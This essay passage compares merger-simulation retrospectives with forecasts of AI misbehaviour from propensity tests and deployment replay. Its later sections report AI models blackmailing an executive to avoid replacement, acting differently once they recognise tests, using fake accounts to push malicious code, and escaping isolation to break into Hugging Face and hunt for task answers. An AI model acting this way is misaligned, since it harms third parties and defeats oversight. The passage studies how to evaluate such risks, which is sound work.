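Prices change for many reasons, so comparing prices before and after a merger can mislead. Suppose the two coffee firms from the earlier example merge, and within a year the first brand goes from $10 to $10.90 a bag, a rise of 9 percent. A poor harvest may have caused part of that. An economist might look at cities where the second firm never sold coffee, since the merger removed no competition there. If the first brand rose from $10 to $10.60 in those cities, the economist can estimate that the price would have risen 6 percent without the merger, and that the merger caused the other 3 percentage points. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. A simulation that had predicted a 4 percent rise from the merger would have been off by only 1 percentage point.

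The estimate depends on the comparison group. If the coffee firm sets one price for a whole region, the merger may push up prices in the comparison cities too, in which case 3 points is too low. Rival brands in the same city face the same coffee harvest, but they often raise their prices when a competitor does. Tea sellers probably wouldn't respond to the merger, but a bad coffee harvest wouldn't affect them much either.

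Procter & Gamble's 1997 purchase of Tambrands shows how much the comparison can matter. Procter & Gamble made Always sanitary pads, and Tambrands made Tampax tampons. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg, 2010) compares the prices of both brands with those of store brands. The price of Always rose by about 5 percent after the merger, but by about 8 percent relative to store-brand pads, because the store brands had become cheaper. The price of Tampax rose by about 4 percent, and by about 5 percent relative to store-brand tampons.

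Weinberg then simulated the merger using only data from before it happened. The models predicted a price increase of about 1 percent for each brand, with narrow margins of error. One model's 95 percent confidence interval for Always was 0.66 to 0.93 percent, but the actual increase was roughly ten times as large. The interval covered only sampling error in the demand estimates, not the possibility that the model of competition was wrong. The 3-point sampling error on a PropensityBench score similarly leaves out the effect of renaming a tool.

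Market shares would not have indicated a problem either. Procter & Gamble made pads and Tambrands made tampons, so the deal didn't increase concentration in either market. According to press reports, the Justice Department reviewed the purchase and allowed it.

### Predictions against outcomes

The earliest large test, *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2003), simulated six American airline mergers from the 1980s and compared the predicted fares with the actual ones. *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* (Weinberg and Hosken 2008) summarises the results. The predictions missed by an average of 11 percentage points with one model of demand and 9 with another. The first model predicted too small a price change in all six cases, and the second predicted too large a change in two of them. Errors of this size are larger than many of the price increases at issue in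 merger cases.

Peters also added post-merger data to the models to find out why the predictions were wrong. New airlines entering the routes and shifts in demand usually explained little of the error. Most of it came from changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed. In the version published in 2006, which covers five mergers, Peters concludes that standard simulations don't generally forecast accurately, and that their assumptions about how firms behave are an important reason. For instance, if a merger makes the remaining airlines less inclined to undercut each other, the usual Bertrand model won't capture the change.

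Weinberg and Hosken compared simulated and actual price changes for two mergers of household brands: Pennzoil with Quaker State motor oil, and Log Cabin with Mrs. Butterworth's breakfast syrup. Both mergers looked worrying in advance because each joined two well-known and probably similar products in a market with few brands. The simulations mostly predicted price increases of less than 5 percent for motor oil and between 5 and 20 percent for syrup. The price of motor oil actually rose by about 4 to 8 percent, and the price of syrup didn't rise.

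An official who relied on these simulations would have worried about the wrong merger. Weinberg and Hosken found that changes in demand after the mergers explained only a small part of the errors. Changes in costs could have explained the rest only if they had exceeded 15 percent, which is implausible for products made as simply as motor oil and syrup. The published version, *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013), is slightly more favorable to the models. Some of the simulations came close to the measured effects, but overall they overstated the increase in one case and understated it in the other.

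The best result for simulation comes from Sweden, where GlaxoSmithKline bought AstraZeneca's painkiller business in 2009. They were the only two companies selling paracetamol there without a prescription. Björnerstedt, who worked at the Swedish competition authority, and Verboven simulated the merger for the authority during its investigation. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* later compared their predictions with two years of actual prices. Their preferred model had predicted an increase of 34 percent. The merged firm's prices rose by 42 percent, or 35 percent relative to its rivals' prices.

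They were evaluating their own prediction, but they had already filed it with the authority, so they couldn't adjust it after seeing the prices. They had also given the authority a second model, with a different assumption about demand, which predicted only 13 percent. They preferred the first because it implied profit margins of about 49 percent, broadly in line with the companies' own cost figures, while the second implied 16 percent. Werden and his co-authors had recommended this check, and in this case it led to the better model.

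Even so, the preferred model got some details wrong. It predicted that the price of GlaxoSmithKline's brand would rise by 60 percent and that of AstraZeneca's by 21 percent, but the two prices rose by roughly the same percentage. It also failed to predict that one rival would raise its prices by more than a token amount and lose market share.

The Swedish authority approved the merger anyway. It expected new competitors to enter once the state pharmacy monopoly ended. Its decision also said the simulation study showed no significant price increases, but that was true only if the merger cut the companies' costs by about a quarter. Prices jumped within a month of the deal. Sweden's medicines regulator had ordered smaller packs, so the merged firm cut its packs from 30 tablets to 20. The pack price of one of its best sellers fell from 41.50 kronor to 38.50, but the price per tablet rose by 39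 percent.

| Merger | Predicted price change | Measured price change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six US airline mergers | Varied by merger | 9 to 11 points from the prediction, on average | Peters |
| Pennzoil and Quaker State motor oil | Mostly under 5% | 4% to 8% | Weinberg and Hosken |
| Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth's syrup | Mostly 5% to 20% | No increase | Weinberg and Hosken |
| Always and Tampax: pads | About 1% | 8% | Weinberg |
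| Always and Tampax: tampons | About 1% | 5% | Weinberg |
| Swedish paracetamol | 34% | 35% to 42% | Björnerstedt and Verboven |

Ten mergers are too few for a reliable error rate, and researchers didn't choose them at random. But these mergers show that prediction errors can be large and go in either direction, so a judge couldn't correct for them by lowering every prediction. Simulation did best in the most extreme merger, which left a single seller of paracetamol. This makes sense, because a prediction of 34 percent can be off by 10 points and still lead to the right decision, which isn't true of a prediction of 4 percent.

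### Ranking mergers and measuring them

A much larger test, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), simulated 101 completed mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods and compared the predictions with the price changes that followed. The simulations typically predicted larger changes than occurred. But they were better at identifying the mergers with large price changes than thresholds based on market concentration or quicker approximations of a merger's effect.

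A method can rank mergers correctly and still get every number wrong. Suppose four mergers raise prices by 0, 1, 3 and 8 percent, and a simulation predicts 2, 4, 9 and 20 percent. An agency with enough lawyers for only one case would choose the right merger to challenge. An agency required to challenge every merger with a predicted price increase above 5 percent would challenge two, one of which would actually raise prices by only 3 percent. Another method might predict 3 percent for all four mergers. Its predictions would be exactly right on average, but they would not help an agency choose between the mergers.

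Statisticians call the ability to rank *discrimination* and the ability to get the numbers right *calibration*. Which one matters more depends on what the prediction is used for. Ranking is enough to decide which mergers deserve a second request, since the agency only needs to find the worst ones. Enforcing a fixed limit requires calibration, and so does estimating harm in dollars, like the 27 cents a month in the AT&T case. Similarly, a test of AI server agents might correctly show that one deletes backups more often than another but overstate both rates fivefold. A regulator could still use that test to decide which agent to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit of 1 in 1,000.

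A regulator can sometimes repair poor calibration. If simulations of packaged-goods mergers usually predict twice the actual price increase, officials can halve the predictions, but they need a record of past errors and some reason to think that the next merger resembles the earlier ones. A correction based on packaged goods might be badly wrong for airlines, where one of the models that Peters tested always predicted too small an increase. Poor discrimination is harder to repair. The simulations ranked the motor oil and syrup mergers in the wrong order, and rescaling the predictions would not have changed that.

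Weinberg and Hosken's results for two mergers and the newer study's results for 101 seem to differ on how well simulation ranks mergers by their price effects. The larger study deserves more weight, since a method that ranks mergers fairly well will still put some pairs in the wrong order. But that study tested how well simulation identifies large price changes, and simulation could do this fairly well while still making many mistakes among mergers whose effects are small or similar.

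### How hospital studies changed the FTC's cases

American hospital mergers are the clearest case of an agency changing its methods after checking the effects of completed mergers. By the early 2000s, the FTC and the Justice Department had practically given up challenging hospital mergers because they thought they couldn't win in federal court. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, started a project to study the mergers that had gone ahead. According to the FTC, the project was meant to measure how the lack of enforcement had affected competition and to produce evidence for new cases.

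The FTC obtained 13 federal injunctions in hospital cases from 2008 to 2018, compared with 2 from 1997 to 2007. Joseph Simons, a later FTC chairman, called the retrospective studies "critical" to the challenges that followed them. *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations* (Balan and Brand, 2015) covers a broader group of health-care providers, including doctors' practices and surgical centres. It counts 12 mergers that the FTC took action against between 2008 and early 2015, compared with one in the previous eight years, and closely links the increase to changes in how economists analysed these mergers, including new simulation methods.

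One of the newer tools, *willingness to pay*, estimates how much patients value having a particular hospital in their insurer's network. If two hospitals are close substitutes, an insurer can drop one and keep the other, so neither can demand a high price. Once they merge, the insurer may have to do without both, which patients would mind far more. The tool measures this difference directly, whereas a concentration figure depends on which other hospitals the court includes in the market.

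The economist Christopher Garmon tested such tools by comparing what each would have indicated before 28 hospital mergers with how prices changed afterward, relative to hospitals that hadn't merged. As the FTC describes the study, willingness to pay and upward pricing pressure were more accurate than traditional concentration measures at flagging the mergers that deserved a closer look, which is again a finding about how well the methods rank mergers.

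The FTC concedes that nobody can measure precisely how much the retrospectives contributed to its court victories. It may have won more injunctions because it brought more cases or chose easier ones. Still, the retrospectives plausibly helped, because in a hospital case after 2008 the FTC's lawyers could point to similar mergers and say what had happened to prices. The government lacked this kind of evidence in its case against AT&T.

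The FTC's economists had been publishing retrospectives since 1984, when two of them studied a pair of mergers in the microfilm industry, but the agency's record in court did not improve until several years after Muris's project began. An AI regulator that wanted the same benefit would have to start collecting data on outcomes well before it needed it.

### Where the agencies draw the line

Retrospectives can also test the authorities' decisions. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2026) studied a comprehensive set of mergers between American makers of packaged goods. In the published version, the average effect on prices was between −0.6 and 1.0 percent, depending on the method. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points, so some mergers raised prices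 a good deal and others lowered them.

The small average price increase doesn't show that the agencies do their job well. Dennis Carlton, the economist who later testified for AT&T, explained why in 2009. If most proposed mergers are harmless, the average will be small even if the agencies allow every harmful one. How strict they are depends on the worst merger they are willing to allow. If officials could predict prices perfectly, the largest price increase among completed mergers would show that limit. Since they can't, a large increase may mean a high limit or just a bad forecast.

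The study separates these two explanations with a model of how an agency decides. Before investigating, the agency has a rough expectation of the price increase, based on facts such as market concentration. The investigation then produces a *noisy signal*, an estimate of the increase that may be too high or too low. The agency combines the two and challenges the merger if the combined estimate is above a threshold.

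Some numbers from a December 2023 draft, in which Bhattacharya and colleagues analysed 130 mergers, show how this works. In that draft, the true effects of similar mergers differed by about 6 percentage points, and the agencies' signals were off by about 4.3 points (both figures are standard deviations). Suppose the agency would expect a merger like this one to raise prices by 2 percent, and its investigation points to 10 percent. Its best estimate is

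2 + (6.0² / (6.0² + 4.3²)) × (10 − 2) ≈ 7.3 percent

The agency moves its estimate about two thirds of the way towards the new figure because the signal is informative but imperfect. It then challenges the merger if its threshold is 5 percent, but not if it is 8 percent.

The remaining uncertainty is about 3.5 points either way, so there is about a 2 percent chance that this merger would have lowered prices. For a merger with a best estimate of exactly 5 percent, the chance is about 8 percent. A somewhat stricter policy would therefore block few mergers that benefit customers. But if the threshold were zero, a merger right at the threshold would be as likely to lower prices as to raise them.

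The agencies have not announced such a threshold, so the researchers inferred it. If many completed mergers raised prices by 3 percent and almost none raised them by 6, the agencies probably have a limit in between and forecast well. If large increases are only a little rarer than they would be without enforcement, the forecasts must be poor. In the published version, Bhattacharya and colleagues find that the agencies act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than 4.8 to 6.3 percent.

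The threshold may reflect the cost of a lawsuit, a tight budget or fear of losing in court rather than a belief that a 4 percent increase is acceptable. The evidence for it is also limited despite the number of mergers studied, because the December 2023 draft counted only ten challenges. Six ended in a remedy, and in the other four the companies abandoned the merger.

The estimates moved considerably as the research went on:

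| Version | Average price effect | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 draft, 126 mergers | 1.5% | 8% to 9% |
| December 2023 draft, 130 mergers | 1.5% | 8% to 9% |
| Later, undated draft | −0.6% to 1.6% | About 4% to 8% |
| Published in 2026 | −0.6% to 1.0% | 4.8% to 6.3% |

In the April 2023 draft by Bhattacharya and colleagues, the agencies looked fairly lax, but their estimated threshold was about a third lower in the published version. The two 2023 drafts gave single figures from a preferred method, while later versions give ranges across several methods. Some of this change was foreseeable from the December draft, in which other methods already gave thresholds between 4 and 8 percent. One of these methods, which could be used for 90 of the mergers, compared prices with those in cities where the merging firms sold very little. It estimated an average price decrease of 0.4 percent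 instead of an increase of 1.5 percent.

The change matters for policy because a legislator who had written the 2023 figures into a law would have misjudged how far the law departed from existing practice. The December draft estimated that if the agencies lowered their threshold from about 8 percent to 5, they would have to challenge almost three times as many mergers, and the average price effect of the mergers that still went ahead would fall by about 1 point. On the published estimates, the agencies may already be close to 5 percent. The published version still finds that a stricter policy would lower prices and would rarely block mergers that reduce them, but would create much more work for the agencies.

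Price changes also don't measure everything customers lose. In the December 2023 draft, the merging firms sold 7 percent less on average after their mergers and cut the number of brands they sold nationally by about 4 percent. Total sales by all firms fell by 2.5 percent. A customer whose usual brand is no longer sold is worse off even if the prices of the remaining brands haven't changed. The FTC acknowledges that most retrospectives focus on short-run prices and that there is less evidence about quality or innovation.

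### The mergers nobody observes

These studies all omit blocked mergers, which have no price effects to measure. The April 2023 draft explains that a merger is studied only if the companies propose it, the agencies allow it or fail to stop it, and a researcher chooses to study it. The worst mergers may never be proposed, because lawyers advise the companies against them.

This can make a good prediction method look bad. Suppose a simulation predicts that each of ten mergers will raise prices by 6 percent. Five would actually raise prices by 10 percent and five by 2 percent, so the simulation is right on average. Suppose officials then read the companies' documents, identify four of the five more harmful mergers, and block them. The six that go ahead raise prices by an average of 3.3 percent, and a researcher who studies them will find that the simulation predicted nearly twice the true increase.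 This could explain some of the overprediction in the 2026 study of 101 mergers, since all of them were completed. If so, an agency that halved its predictions to correct for the error would start allowing harmful mergers.

Selection can even reverse a relationship. In the December 2023 draft's comparison of different mergers, prices rose *less* in markets that were more concentrated after the merger, probably because companies propose, and agencies allow, mergers in very concentrated markets only when they have good reason to expect little harm. Across cities affected by the same merger, the merging firms' prices rose more in the more concentrated ones. In both comparisons, prices rose more where the merger *increased* concentration more. Across completed mergers, an extra 100 points on the HHI went with a further price increase of about 0.5 percentage points, or an estimated 0.7 after correcting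 for the mergers that the agencies had stopped or changed.

Much of the dispute over John Kwoka's book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* is about which mergers to study. Kwoka, an economist, collected published retrospectives and found an average price increase of about 7.2 percent. Many people took this as strong evidence that American enforcement was too lax. Michael Vita and David Osinski published a critical review of the book in 2018, and Bhattacharya and colleagues object that published studies are not a fair sample. Researchers tend to study mergers that made the news, have convenient data, or are likely to produce a publishable result.

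To avoid this problem, Bhattacharya and colleagues included every deal worth more than $280 million in which the companies sold competing packaged goods in the same area. Their average is far below Kwoka's. Part of the difference may come from the industries, since published retrospectives often concern airlines, hospitals and petrol, where companies may behave differently from makers of packaged goods.

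Kwoka answered the objection about selection by arguing that researchers study mergers partly because the agencies scrutinized them, so the published studies may show what happens close to the line between allowing a merger and challenging it. On this reading, 7.2 percent is a reasonable estimate of what the agencies tolerate, and it is not far above the published threshold of 4.8 to 6.3 percent. But it is a poor estimate of what mergers do in general, and anyone who quotes it as the effect of a typical merger is probably overstating the harm by several percentage points.

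One way to look into the gap is to study mergers too small to require notifying the authorities. As the December 2023 draft reports, a study of pharmaceutical mergers by Feng and colleagues found larger price increases after mergers below the notification threshold than after those above it. This is consistent with advance review stopping or discouraging some of the worst deals, although small mergers may differ from large ones in other ways.

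Another way to check predictions is to follow mergers that went ahead despite an agency's opposition. Some American states can approve a hospital merger and shield it from federal antitrust law. In 2018 the two largest hospital systems in the area where northeast Tennessee meets southwest Virginia merged with such approval, despite antitrust concerns. The only two hospitals in Huntington, West Virginia, also combined after the FTC dropped its case against them because the state had approved the merger. The FTC then ordered both hospital systems and five health insurers to hand over data so it could track prices, quality, access to care and wages over several years. Two mergers are too few to establish an error rate, but they let the agency check predictions it couldn't have tested if the mergers had been blocked.

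## Whether propensity evaluations predict behaviour in real use

An AI developer can test a model, release it, and count within weeks how often it misbehaves with customers, whereas merger economists wait years to learn whether their predictions were right. Few developers have published a comparison of their test results with a model's behaviour after release. The most detailed public example is probably OpenAI's, but it mainly concerns a chatbot, so it is only a partial guide to something like the server agent.

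### Replaying real conversations

Most propensity tests use situations that researchers made up. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used real ones instead. Their method has four steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove details that could identify anyone.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
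3. A second language model, the grader, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool.
4. The share of bad replies of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the same behaviour in real conversations.

For the server agent, the engineers would give the new version last month's customer requests and see what it does with each. They wouldn't have to guess what share of servers are short of disk space, because those cases would appear among the requests about as often as they do in real use.

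The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, they wrote down their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although the forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release. They compared the method with a common type of safety test, built from "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave, and with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

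| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will a behaviour become more or less common? (13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more) | Replayed conversations | Right in 12 |
| The same 13 cases | Challenging prompts | Right in 7 |
| How common will it be in GPT-5.4? | Replay against challenging prompts | Replay closer for 6 of 9 behaviours |
| The same question | Replay against "no change" | Replay closer for 11 of 20, but no better overall |
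| How common will "calculator hacking" be in GPT-5.4? | Replayed conversations | Forecast 1.7 per 100,000 replies, actual rate 35.2 |

The challenging prompts gave the right prediction in 7 of 13 cases, which is about as good as tossing a coin. This matters because developers' safety documents often report tests of this kind.

The replay forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. If the forecast for the server agent was 1 deletion in 1,000 tasks, an error of up to fivefold would mean a true rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. A regulator could use such a forecast to tell a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000, but not to enforce a limit of 1 in 500.

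The "no change" forecast did well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Replay was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is encouraging, but the researchers could identify those 11 categories only after the release, and a regulator has to decide before it.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that with a perfect match, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

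A test that perfectly matches real use is much harder to build for an agent, because what the agent does next depends on the files and servers it finds. Testing an unreleased model on customers' servers could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They then asked a language model, acting as judge, to pick the real session from a pair. The judge picked the imitation 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool results. Realistic tools should improve forecasts of how agents behave, but they are not evidence that the forecasts are right.

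Another weakness of the study is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader overlooks a certain kind of lie in the test, it will probably overlook it in real conversations too, and the forecast will look accurate. Merger retrospectives mostly avoid this problem because shop prices are recorded at the till and don't need interpretation.

### What outsiders can check

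Regulators and universities usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models.

For 95 percent of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the forecast. The method ranked the models on a given behaviour moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. As with the simulations of packaged-goods mergers, the rough order was easier to predict than the numbers.

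The errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is finished. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of what agents do. The public data are therefore weakest for agents, which can delete a database by mistake.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies and compared their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The 11 models on both lists appeared in almost the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and a regulator who used either ranking as evidence about sabotage would need to find out.

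### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. If the engineers know roughly which situations are dangerous, they can sample those more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work.

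For example, suppose 1 percent of the server agent's tasks involve cleaning a disk that holds backups, and the agent deletes the backups in 2 of every 1,000 such tasks. A random sample of 100,000 tasks would contain about 1,000 of these tasks and 2 deletions. If the engineers instead fill half the sample with these tasks, they should see about 100 deletions in 50,000, which gives a much more precise estimate of the deletion rate. They then multiply that rate by the tasks' true share, 1 percent, to get an overall rate of 2 in 100,000.

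Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so researchers can often calculate the chance of a particular harmful output even if they never see it. The team calculated this chance for a modest number of prompts and examined how the highest value grew as they added more. In their model, −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the highest chance found, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

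Suppose the worst of 100 disk-cleaning situations has a 1 in 10 million chance of a deletion, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Extending this trend to a million situations gives a worst-case chance of about 1 in 6,000. Engineers who have never seen a deletion can therefore forecast that some customer may face a situation where one is more than a hundred times as likely as in the worst situation tested. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

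The method assumes that behaviour in untested situations follows the same pattern as in tested ones. If the agent deletes backups only when it encounters a file system released after the tests, the line will not predict the deletions.

### When a model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), and how often it included "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

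| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Invented tests for scheming | Invented tests for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model classed it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model wrote that it was in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasoned about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The copies could spot nearly every invented test, often from clues as simple as exam-style formatting. But the model mentioned being tested in about a quarter of the scheming tests and hardly any of the cheating ones. A developer who counts only what a model writes down could badly underestimate how often it can recognise a test. Replay largely avoids this problem because its conversations are real up to the last reply.

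Models also appear to behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that raising models' awareness of being evaluated reduced their covert actions, and lowering it increased them. Anthropic also found in 2025 that damping the internal activity associated with recognising a test made some misbehaviour more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the direction of the effect suggests that a good score in an obvious test should count for less than a bad one.

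A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to correct for this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Allowing for chance, the rate in this set-up is between 11 and 35 percent. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

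Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, the two organisations that know most about the runs, disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test. A court would have to decide which explanation was right before accepting the improvement as evidence of safety.

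Behaviour that appears only in tests can still cause harm if a model mistakes the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the models online, and they broke into real companies' systems.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

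Perhaps the best-known staged test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's goals, blackmail almost disappeared.

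Critics called the scenario artificial. The researchers had placed the secret and the threat side by side and closed off the gentler options, so a model that treated the emails as a story could easily see what was supposed to happen next. One of Anthropic's results partly supports the criticism. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was being tested. The artificial setting may therefore have lowered the rate, although the runs could have differed in other ways.

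Anthropic replied that it had built the scenario to find out whether models would do such a thing at all, before anyone gave them that much freedom, and that it knew of no real case. That is a good answer to the objection that the test was pointless, but it doesn't make the 96 percent figure a forecast. Almost no office assistant will ever face that situation, so the share of uses in the expected-harm formula would be close to zero, though nobody knows its exact value.

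### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran on isolated machines, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. From July 8, agents got around the isolation and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*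 (2026).

ExploitGym measured capability. OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack the surrounding infrastructure only after the incident, so there was no propensity score that could have been right or wrong. There were plenty of warnings, however:

- On May 8, an agent in training had a task it couldn't finish without internet access, and it tried to break into an internal software service to get it.
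- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet against the rules.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it could continue.
- On July 5, staff found that somebody had taken over the internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7.

These recorded acts were far more specific than a benchmark score. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the managers handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. A duty to report each such act to someone outside the project might have achieved more than a better test.

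The incident also bears on the complaint that staged tests are unrealistic. PropensityBench, for instance, uses tasks that a model can't finish within the rules. ExploitGym had 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI hadn't intended to make the May 8 task impossible either. Impossible tasks evidently arise by accident, and the behaviour that followed was the kind that pressure tests are designed to detect. The tests still don't predict how often such behaviour will occur.

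In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. An official who had tested only this customer version could have concluded that the model posed little risk. That might have been true for customers, but the damage occurred in a set-up that no customer used.

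It is unclear whether the breach described in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) was a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt, and Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, adding that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The first two grounds therefore appear not to apply. The third would require something like a violation of data protection law, and OpenAI reports access to "limited internal data". The fourth depends on whether stolen code and the cost of cleaning up count as serious harm to property.

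The incident probably doesn't meet the Act's definition, but it comes close enough to make the question difficult. The Code of Practice is clearer because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. It is still disputed whether any of these duties cover a prototype that is not on the market.

### METR's view of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It considered the models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, expected little harm from their known faults, thought severe hidden faults very unlikely, and expected its safeguards to catch much of what remained. It conceded that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

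METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

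In the terms of the Supreme Court's coal case, METR relied on the models being unable to do the damage rather than disinclined to do it. Inability is usually the stronger argument, but it stops holding as models improve. The argument for a more capable model would have to rest on propensity evidence, which played little part in this one.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A clean test result is of little use to a regulator unless the test is known to detect the fault when it is present. Developers can check this by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether their tests detect it. In its report, Anthropic draws on experience with roughly this kind of adversarial training, and on that evidence alone it rates severe, pervasive hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". After seeing examples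 that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but redacted nothing.

### A retrospective programme for AI

Merger control's error rates are known because people compared forecasts with outcomes. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

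Before release, the developer would register a prediction by filing the exact version, the definition of the behaviour, the grader, the mix of situations and a range for the expected rate. For the server agent, the range might be "1 to 5 unrequested deletions per 10,000 disk-cleaning tasks". Björnerstedt and Verboven's forecast for the Swedish painkiller merger is credible because the authority already had it on file. OpenAI's registered hypotheses for GPT-5.4 are a good start, and one of them failed, which is some sign that the exercise was honest.

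Using sampled logs from real use to measure how often a behaviour occurs, to within about 20 percent, takes roughly 100 events. If the server agent makes 1 deletion in 10,000 tasks and does 10,000 tasks a day, recording 100 deletions would take a million tasks, or 100 days. The developer might have replaced the version by then, so for rare behaviour the programme would have to accept rougher figures or sample risky tasks more heavily.

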